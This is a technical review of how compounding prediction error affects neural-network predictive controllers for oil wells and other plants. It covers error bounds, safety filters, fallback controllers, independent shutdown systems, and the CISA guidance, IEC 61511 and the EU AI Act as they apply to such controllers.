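A margin built up one step at a time can be much larger than the real error, even when the feedback rule is good. The set of states that a plant could reach usually has a complicated shape, so the controller encloses it in a simple one, such as a box or an ellipse. The enclosure includes states that the plant cannot reach, and the controller calculates the next step from the whole enclosure, so the excess can build up.

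*State space models vs. multi-step predictors in predictive control* (Köhler, Wabersich and colleagues, 2022) compares this procedure with direct multi-step predictors for linear plants with uncertain coefficients. A direct predictor has a separate error bound for each future step, estimated directly from data, so errors don't have to be carried forward from one step to the next. The resulting margin depends on the starting state and the planned inputs, because an uncertain coefficient causes a larger error when it multiplies a larger number. Apart from two simplifications in the derivation, the margin is as small as the uncertainty allows.

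In *Robust multi-rate predictive control using multi-step prediction models learned from data*, Terzi, Farina and colleagues (2021) prove that, for stable linear plants, the worst-case error of their direct predictors is never larger than that of any one-step model applied repeatedly. They tested the method on a simulated three-state plant with disturbances and a noisy sensor, using 1,000 data points. The output had to stay within ±10. To leave room for error, an earlier method from the same group kept the planned output within ±7.7 at every step. The new method's limits ranged from ±7.4 to ±9.3, depending on the step, which cut the average margin from 2.3 to about 1.4. Only the second step had a stricter limit under the new method.

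*Homothetic tube model predictive control with multi-step predictors* (Saccani, Ferrari-Trecate and colleagues, 2023) uses the same plant. Over a fifty-step plan, a tube of the simplest shape grew without limit when built from a one-step model but stayed narrow when built from ten-step predictors. A more complicated shape would have prevented the one-step tube's growth, but the optimiser would have needed roughly a thousand times as many variables and constraints.

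### Why direct predictors can leave the controller without a plan

Separately fitted predictors may be inconsistent. Applying a ten-step predictor twice, for example, does not generally give the same answer as the twenty-step predictor. The margins they need can also differ. Suppose the ten-step predictor needs a margin of 0.006 and the nine-step predictor, fitted from different data, needs 0.009. A plan that keeps the pressure ten steps ahead 0.007 inside the limit is acceptable now. A minute later, that moment is nine steps away, and the plan breaks the tightened limit even if the plant has done exactly what the plan predicted.

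Terzi and Saccani and their colleagues avoid the problem by planning only every ten steps, always with the same set of predictors. The controller then applies ten inputs in a row without reacting to new measurements, which would take ten minutes for the gas-lifted well. Köhler and colleagues point out that it is therefore unclear in advance whether smaller margins lead to better control.

The controller in *Robust Multi-step Model Predictive Control with Guaranteed Stability* (Steffen and Cannon, 2026) keeps the smaller margins and still plans at every step. Two valid error bounds for the same moment both hold, so if the new nine-step prediction breaks a limit, the controller replaces it with the ten-step prediction it made one step earlier, which already passed the check. It can repeat this at later steps, using older and older predictions. No older prediction reaches the final step, so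 if that step fails the check, the controller shortens the horizon and lengthens it again as soon as it can.

Under these rules, a problem that is solvable at the start stays solvable. The plant stays within its limits at all times, and its average cost stays below a fixed value. The proof assumes that the controller measures the full state, that a suitable terminal set exists, and that the designer knows, for every step of the horizon, an error bound that holds for all allowed states and inputs.

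Steffen and Cannon's example is a simulated nonlinear plant with two states, a ten-step horizon and an input between −0.35 and 0.35. Without control, the plant's equations amplify a small difference near the target by about 62% a step. The feedback rule reduces the poles there to 0.92 and 0.25, so differences shrink. Steffen and Cannon then doubled the error bounds for the third and fourth prediction steps to make the predictors disagree. The optimisation became unsolvable at the first and second time steps after the start. Substitution repaired it both times, and the controller needed none from the third time step on. The example confirms that the repair works, but it contains no learned model. The multi-step predictors repeatedly applied the plant's own equations, which gave the researchers valid error bounds that a neural network would not come with.

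### What changes with a neural network

The main ideas carry over from linear models to neural ones. Köhler and colleagues expect direct predictors to have an even larger advantage for nonlinear plants, where propagating a set of states through the model is harder. The difficulty is finding an error bound that is both valid and small enough to be useful.

A bound based on the amplification factor often fails the second requirement. *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control* (Xu, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) explains why the problem is especially severe for networks that read a window of past samples. At each step the window shifts by one place, and nearly all of its entries move unchanged. An error in one of them stays the same size until it leaves the window, so the ordinary amplification factor cannot be below 1, even for a very stable plant. The margin therefore grows at least in proportion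 to the horizon. The riser network, with its 16 past samples, would have this problem. Measuring some entries in different units can help, as it did for the matrix with two poles of 0.9, but good units are hard to find for a large network.

Xu and colleagues instead set the margins from observed errors, using a statistical method called conformal prediction. They run the network on its own output from many recorded starting points, with the recorded inputs, and note the error at each step. For a miss rate of $\alpha$ and $m$ rollouts, the margin at a given step is the error that ranks

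$$\lceil (m+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

from the smallest. With 99 rollouts and a 10% miss rate, it is the 90th smallest error. A new rollout will then stay within the margin at that step at least 90% of the time, whatever the network looks like inside.

This guarantee requires the new rollout to come from the same mix of situations as the recorded ones. An optimiser tends to break that condition by choosing unusual inputs, as happened with the gas-network surrogate of Adebiyi and colleagues. Small miss rates also need many rollouts. With the 100 rollouts of the gas-lift study, a 1% miss rate would make the margin at each step equal to the largest error found, and a 0.1% miss rate would need at least 999 rollouts. Because the guarantee covers one step at a time, a 1% miss rate at each of fifty steps allows a chance of up to 50% that the error exceeds its margin at one or more steps.

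The researchers tested the margins on a four-storey apartment block in a detailed building simulator, during the coldest week of the year. The controller set four thermostats every 15 minutes to save on electricity while keeping eight zones between 19 and 24°C. With the margins, two controllers that compute their settings with a trained network had no temperature violations in a stress test, and a controller that optimises online had 99.4% fewer than it had without margins. At long horizons, the margins sometimes exceeded 2.5°C at each end of the five-degree band, which left no allowed temperature. Training the network on rollouts reduced this problem.

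A second set of test cases provided a guaranteed minimum probability that the next step stays within the limits. The median guarantee was 0.814 when the model and the controller were trained together, and 0, which guarantees nothing, when they were trained one after the other. Neither version had any violations in the stress test. Even a guarantee of 0.814 would allow a violation in nearly one step out of five, which is far from what a pressure limit in a well would require.

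### Using the surrogate only for a first guess

If no one can bound the network's error tightly, the controller can use the network for speed and base its final decision on a model that engineers trust more. The reactor controller of Beja-Battais and colleagues, described earlier, uses the surrogate's plan only as a starting point for an optimisation on the full model.

The reactor must follow the electricity grid's changing demand for 24 hours. The controller moves the control rods and must never let the power in the top and bottom halves of the core become too unequal. The researchers simulated cases in which the demand schedule or the objective changed at the last minute, so the previous plan was a poor starting point. They ran five iterations on the full model from each of several starting points and compared the resulting objective values with the one reached by starting with the rods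 at rest.

| Starting point | Median cost reduction, new schedule | Median cost reduction, new objective |
|---|---|---|
| Previous plan | 31% | 29% |
| Network trained to imitate optimal plans | 72% | 36% |
| Plan optimised on the surrogate | 91% | 61% |

The imitating network also required about 100 hours of solving full-scale problems to generate its training data, while the surrogate's data took less than one hour.

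Before the full model corrected them, the surrogate's plans broke the power-balance limit in 35% of runs. Five iterations on the full model reduced this to 5%, and ten reduced it to zero. Twenty iterations take about twenty minutes, so ten take about ten minutes, which is the time between control moves. The safety of this design therefore depends on completing the second optimisation, on the full model, and Beja-Battais and colleagues keep it for that reason.

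Compounding error still reduces the benefit. The cost of the surrogate's plan exceeds that of the best plan by at most $2K_JM$, where $M$ is the largest rollout error for any allowed input and $K_J$ describes how steeply the cost changes with the states. A poor surrogate can be worse than none, as two simpler types of network left the cost about 70% higher after five iterations than starting with the rods at rest. Even with the best surrogate, the cost in the worst run was 15% higher than with the resting start after five iterations. All these figures describe optimisation on the full model, so they exclude the effect of any difference between that model and a real reactor.

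This design is difficult to use for the gas-lifted well because the optimiser often crashed when it worked with the original pressure formulas. Simulating a finished plan is easier than optimising one because it needs no derivatives. An engineer could therefore let the network choose the valve openings, then simulate them once with the well equations before applying the first opening. This would catch the network's errors in solving the equations, but not errors in the equations themselves.

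### Checking each input before it reaches the plant

A safety filter performs such a check routinely. The main controller proposes an input, and the filter checks whether a plan starting with that input can stay within tightened limits and end in a terminal set. If so, the filter leaves the input unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes the nearest input that can start such a plan.

Suppose a plant has a single state that follows $x_{k+1} = 1.2x_k + u_k$, with a model error of up to 0.01 per step and an input between −0.1 and 0.1. If the state rises above 0.45, even the strongest correction may not stop it from growing, because $1.2 \times 0.45 - 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.45$. The filter therefore has to keep the state at or below 0.45. If the state is 0.4 and the main controller proposes an input of 0.05, the next state could be 0.54, which is above that threshold. The filter lowers the input to −0.04,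 the highest value that keeps the next state at 0.45 or less. A filter that waited until the state crossed a real limit at, say, 0.8 would act too late.

The filter does not have to run the plant efficiently, so it can use a cruder model with wide margins. The filter offers little protection if it uses the same network as the controller and no margin, because it would approve every plan that the network wrongly predicts to be safe.

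### Flagging unfamiliar states

One way to find out where a network is unreliable is to train several and compare them. Networks that start from different random weights tend to agree where they have seen enough data and to differ elsewhere. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, build a safety filter on such an ensemble. Each network predicts the next state and the amount of random noise in the plant. The filter then computes

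$$\frac{\text{noise variance}}{\text{noise variance} + \text{variance between the networks}}$$

for each state variable and takes the average. The result is near 1 where the networks agree and near 0 where they differ. The filter accepts only plans that keep this score above a threshold for the whole horizon, so an optimiser cannot exploit a region that the data never covered. It surrounds each plan with a tube for the random noise.

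In a test on a simulated pole balanced on a cart, all 100,000 trajectories stayed inside the tube, with the constants in the error bound assumed known. The researchers then used the filter to protect a learning controller on three simulated machines, the most complex a drone with 12 state variables. Fewer violations occurred than with an earlier ensemble filter that lacked the agreement test, and the controllers learned about equally well with either filter. To simplify the method for these runs, the researchers left out the feedback rule inside the prediction, which they acknowledge breaks the formal guarantees. They name the slow optimisation as a main limitation and have not yet tested the filter on hardware.

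Agreement among networks is evidence of accuracy only if their errors are independent. Networks trained on the same well equations would all learn the simplification that tubing friction responds instantly to the gas-lift choke, so they would agree with each other and be wrong about the real well. Disagreement within an ensemble trained on a simulator can therefore show that a state lies outside the simulated data, but it cannot show that the simulator is wrong.

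Comparing predictions with what the plant then does can reveal that kind of error. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, describe a filter that switches to a safer policy when the range of likely outcomes includes a dangerous one. The range widens as the filter's recent predictions get worse and narrows as they improve. In simulations of a car and a robot, this filter led to fewer violations than one with a fixed threshold, especially in situations outside the training data. The method limits how often the range is wrong in the long run, which the researchers call a soft guarantee. Because the range adjusts only after a prediction has been checked, the filter may react too late to the first error.

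### Falling back to a simpler controller

When a check fails, another policy has to control the valves. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) lists a standard method that switches to a backup policy whenever it cannot certify that the plant could recover from the proposed input. As the example with the limit of 0.45 shows, the test has to come before the input is applied, because a backup is useful only in states from which it can still succeed.

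Tube MPC already includes a backup. If the optimiser fails or runs out of time, the controller can continue with the last plan that passed the check, apply its feedback rule to each new measurement, and switch to the terminal set's simple rule when the plan ends. This works only if the error bounds were right and the sensor is working. If the check failed because the plant had left the tube, the old plan's guarantee no longer holds either.

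A sensible backup for a gas-lifted well would not use the network. It could move both valves to settings at which the model well is stable, according to Jahanshahi and colleagues, and hold them there, though this would reduce production. Engineers would first have to determine which states this works from, because a well that is already surging may take several cycles to settle after the choke closes, and its pressure could cross a limit in the meantime.

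## What protects a real plant when the predictions are wrong?

Safety filters and backup policies usually depend on the same sensors as the predictive controller, and often on the same computer. A producing well also has protection that does not rely on prediction. Process engineers arrange this protection in layers, so that each layer can act if the others fail.

The first layer of protection is the physical and programmed limits on valves and motors, such as how far and how fast a choke can move. The second is the basic control loops, usually PI or PID controllers, which each hold one pressure, level or flow at a set value. In many plants the predictive controller only adjusts these set values and doesn't move valves itself. The third layer is alarms and the operators who answer them. The last is the shutdown system, which has its own sensors, logic and valves. It closes the well when a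 pressure or level crosses a fixed trip point, regardless of the predictive controller's output.

| What goes wrong | Possible consequence | Layer that should catch it | What may get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller sees a pressure limit too late | Overpressure in the wellhead or flowline | Alarm, then shutdown system | Excursions below the trip point |
| A valve move sets off slugging | Pressure surges, flooded separator, erosion | Basic pressure loop, then a high-level trip | Surges that stay between the trip points |
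| The controller pushes a pump outside its operating range | Overheating, early pump failure | Speed limits, then the motor's own protection | Slow wear within the trip limits |
| The solver returns no answer | Valves stay where they were | Basic control loops | Drift, if no loop holds the well steady |
| The reservoir changes after training | Lost production, possibly slugging | Operators who compare predictions with measurements | Slow decline that breaks no limit |

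### A pressure limit seen too late

Suppose the wellhead pressure is rising by 1 bar per minute and opening the choke takes six minutes to stop the rise. The controller must then act while the pressure is at least 6 bar below the trip point. If the network predicts only half the true rise, it forecasts an increase of 3 bar over those six minutes, so the controller may wait until the pressure is 3 bar below the trip point. New measurements every minute do not help, because the network still underpredicts the rise that follows.

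If the controller's limit is the trip point itself, the pressure reaches it three minutes after the choke starts to open, and the shutdown system closes the well. If engineers have set the limit 4 bar below the trip point, the controller acts when the pressure is 7 bar below the trip point, and the pressure peaks 1 bar below it. The pressure exceeds the controller's limit by 3 bar and the operators probably get an alarm, but the well keeps producing.

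The 4 bar gap serves the same purpose as constraint tightening, although engineers tend to choose such gaps from experience and not from an error bound. The gap is also expensive, because much of the profit from predictive control comes from running closer to the limits. A company that narrows the gap when it installs a neural controller gives up protection just when it is least certain how large the prediction errors will be.

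### Damage that stays within the trip limits

A shutdown system reacts when a pressure, level or temperature crosses a threshold, but slugging, in which the flow surges, can do harm without crossing one. Soares, de Souza and Secchi report in *Development of a Model Predictive Control for Stabilization* that a gas-lifted well becomes unstable when too little gas is available. A controller whose model misplaces the limit of stable flow could start the surges by cutting lift gas to save it or by opening the production choke to gain flow. A level trip closes the well if the surges flood the separator, but if they stay below every trip point, the well can surge for days, producing less and wearing out its pipes and valves. A basic control loop that measures bottom-hole pressure and moves the choke can damp the surges, but only if the engineers designed it to.

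Electric submersible pumps have a similar gap in their protection. At each speed, a pump suits a range of flows. Below that range, the impellers press down on their bearings and the passing liquid may cool the motor too little. Above it, the impellers push upwards. If the pressure at the intake drops too far, gas comes out of solution and enters the pump. The motor's protection stops the pump when the current or temperature gets too high, but it may not react to months spent slightly outside the flow range. The damage shows up later, when the pump fails and a rig has to pull it out. Simpler controllers avoid these conditions by staying well inside the pump's limits, and a predictive controller is attractive partly because it can run closer to them.

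### A solver that returns no answer

The optimiser may fail to return a plan, as it often did in the gas-lift study, so the controller needs a rule for what to do when this happens. The usual choices are to leave the valves where they are or to continue with the last good plan. In a stable well, either is harmless for a while. In a well where small differences grow by 10% a minute, a deviation of 1% of the operating range reaches 10% in about 24 minutes.

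Basic loops remove most of this danger if they can hold the well steady by themselves. If the optimiser then fails, the only consequence is that the set values are no longer the best ones. In the gas-lift and riser simulations, the predictive controller moved the valves directly with no loop underneath, so an engineer would have to add one before using either design on a real well.

A solver that runs out of time and returns a poor plan may be worse than one that crashes, because nothing alerts the operators. The control program can guard against this by accepting a plan only when the solver reports that it has converged and that the plan respects the limits. This check does not catch a plan that the network wrongly predicts will stay within the limits.

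### A reservoir that changes after training

In the first well of the gas-lift study, at a bottom-hole pressure of 95 bar, a fall in reservoir pressure from 160 to 155 bar would cut the inflow by about 8%. A network trained for 160 bar would overestimate the inflow at every step, so its errors would add up over the rollout.

A disturbance estimate can keep the measured pressure on target despite this error, but it also makes the change harder to notice because it removes the tracking error that would have alerted the operators. It does not move the point at which the model predicts the well will start surging. Karacelik and Holden name falling reservoir pressure as a cause of riser slugging, so the model may become less accurate just as slugging becomes more likely.

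Karacelik and Holden trained their network offline, but they would prefer one that keeps learning while the plant runs, because slugging is so sensitive to operating conditions. They note that such a network needs reliable measurements, a way to detect drift, and safeguards against instability and against forgetting what it learned earlier. For safety-critical plants that have a defensible physical model, they usually prefer controllers that use the physics.

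Operators could detect drift by rerunning the network's predictions on recent data. Once an hour, a program would start the network from the state estimated fifty minutes earlier, run it forward with the valve openings the controller actually applied, and compare the result with the measured pressures. For a small network, this takes very little computation. Comparing the measurements with the plan made fifty minutes earlier would not work, because the controller has replanned at every step since and applied different valve openings.

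### How often the shutdown system has to act

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, treats the ordinary control system as a possible cause of accidents. Unless the control system meets the standard, a company may not assume that its dangerous failures occur less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years. The company must also keep the shutdown system sufficiently separate from the control system, and it may claim at most a tenfold risk reduction from the control system. A company can therefore claim little risk reduction from a pressure limit inside a predictive controller, however accurate the network is.

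A poor network can increase the risk even when the shutdown system works as designed. Suppose the shutdown system fails one time in a hundred when a well needs it. If the control system creates that need once every eleven years, the shutdown system fails about once every 1,100 years. If prediction errors create the need every year, it fails about once every hundred years. Across 200 wells, that is two failures a year instead of one every five or six years. Relief valves and the strength of the pipe may still prevent an accident in most of these cases, but the shutdown system no longer gives the protection its designers intended.

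A trip caused by a bad prediction loses production and also shows that the plant had to rely on its last layer of protection. A company can directly measure how much it relies on that layer by counting trips before and after it installs a neural controller. Trips are rare on any one well, so the company will need a long record or many wells.

### What runs on real plants

The clearest field result for a well is the 10% production gain at Petrobras that Karacelik and Holden cite. The feedback loops beneath the predictive controller there were both part of the control scheme and the second layer of protection. Karacelik and Holden also cite a 9% gain that Gerevini and colleagues reported in 2018 with a nonlinear predictive controller, but do not say whether it came from a real well. Few publications describe slugging control in the field, and many of them give too little detail for others to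 repeat the work.

No published account appears to describe a producing well where a controller uses a neural one-step predictor to plan valve movements in closed loop. The ExxonMobil system sets gas injection rates, not valve movements, and Ma and Zhou's excavator controller did not feed its predictions back.

In 2018, the AI company DeepMind announced that its neural networks were directly controlling the cooling of several Google data centres. Every five minutes, the networks predicted how different actions would affect energy use, and the local control system checked the chosen action before carrying it out. Operators could switch back to conventional control at any time. The learned model worked above ordinary automation, much as the linear model did on the Petrobras well.

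No public incident report seems to trace an accident to accumulated prediction error, but this is weak evidence of safety because so few controllers are in service. If ten of them had each run for a year without an incident, the true rate could still be as high as one incident per controller every three or four years, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand years would take about 3,000 years of operation without an incident, added up over all controllers.

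Companies may also fail to recognise such incidents. When a shutdown system closes a well in time, the company records the event as lost production and may give the cause as "high pressure" without mentioning the controller. To find out whether a rollout caused the trip, an investigator would need the state estimate, the plan and the network version from the minutes before it, which many control systems may not store.

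### Guidance from security agencies

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, voluntary guidance on using AI with the computers that run physical equipment. The guidance lists model drift among the main risks and advises operators to decide in advance how much performance or safety can be lost before the plant returns to conventional control. It also recommends caution with AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

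CISA and its partners advise limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop. A controller that plans once a minute makes 1,440 decisions a day, too many for a person to sensibly approve one by one. It is more practical for operators to approve the limits and the range of set values, and for an independent sensor or a safety threshold to trigger a request for human intervention. Operators must then be able to take over. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skill of running equipment by hand and that false alarms distract them, and both would make human intervention less reliable.

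The guidance recommends testing first on purpose-built infrastructure, then on more realistic systems, including hardware in the loop, and only then in production. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the real control equipment runs against a simulated plant. This can expose timing and communication problems, such as a solver that is too slow. It reveals prediction errors only to the extent that the simulator differs from the network's training equations in the same ways as the real well does. The guidance also mentions virtualised controllers as a faster option when physical effects do not need modelling, but those effects are the main thing to test in a predictor.

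### Functional safety standards and offshore rules

According to the CISA guidance, current international technical standards for AI are mostly aimed at ordinary IT systems. ISO/IEC TR 5469 does cover machinery and plants. It is a technical report on AI and functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a protective system working correctly. The report distinguishes AI inside a safety function from conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control. An independent shutdown system protecting a plant run by a neural predictive controller is a conventional safety function. A safety filter built from neural networks puts AI inside the safety function, which makes it much harder to show that the system is reliable enough.

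Norway's offshore regulator, the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil), requires a process safety system that can perform its functions independently of other systems. A company that lets a neural controller adjust the production choke still needs separate equipment that closes the well when the pressure gets too high, whatever tests the network has passed.

### Which plants the EU AI Act covers

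The European Union's AI Act puts some uses of AI into a high-risk class, with duties that include risk management, testing and human oversight. For critical infrastructure, this class consists of AI systems that serve as safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Oil is not on the list. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which it published for consultation in May, make the boundaries clearer:

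| Plant | Position under the critical-infrastructure rule |
|---|---|
| Oil well, riser or oil pipeline | Outside, because the gas category excludes the oil subsector |
| Gas production or gas pipeline | Covered, if the other conditions hold |
| Drinking-water supply | Covered, if the other conditions hold |
| Nuclear reactor | Outside, though electrical parts of the power station may be covered |
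| Hydrogen electrolyser | Outside, because the electricity category excludes hydrogen production |

A member state must also have identified the operator as a critical entity, and the AI system must be a safety component. So the same neural controller could be high-risk on a gas pipeline and outside the rule on an oil well with equally dangerous pressures. A system outside the rule may still be high-risk if it is part of a product that EU safety legislation covers.

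The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed what counts as a safety component in July 2026. An AI system used only for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation or automation is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Most neural predictive controllers optimise production, so their classification depends on what would happen if they failed. The Commission's draft advises taking into account any backup system that directly protects the infrastructure and could prevent the harm. The controller of a gas pipeline with a strong independent shutdown system might therefore fall outside the high-risk class.

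However, the draft predates the July regulation and may be too narrow. It covers only systems that perform a protective function, while the binding text also covers systems whose failure is dangerous. A neural safety filter would qualify under both, because its purpose is to prevent harm. Adding a filter could therefore bring a gas company under stricter rules than running the controller without one. Having a person approve the controller's decisions would not by itself take the controller out of the class.

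The July regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems in critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

### Testing over the whole prediction horizon

None of these documents appears to require a test over the controller's full prediction horizon. IEC 61511 sets requirements for the shutdown system, which makes no predictions. ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report, so it cannot impose requirements. The Norwegian rules mostly specify what equipment has to achieve and let the company choose the method.

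The AI Act comes closer for the plants it covers, because it requires developers to test high-risk systems against measures that suit their purpose. One-step error is hard to defend as a suitable measure for a controller that plans fifty steps ahead, but the Act does not specify which measure to use. CISA and its partners advise operators to understand the states in which an AI system can give inaccurate results, and to validate models in simulation before deployment. An oil company could follow that advice in good faith and still deploy a network that its developers had tested only one step ahead.
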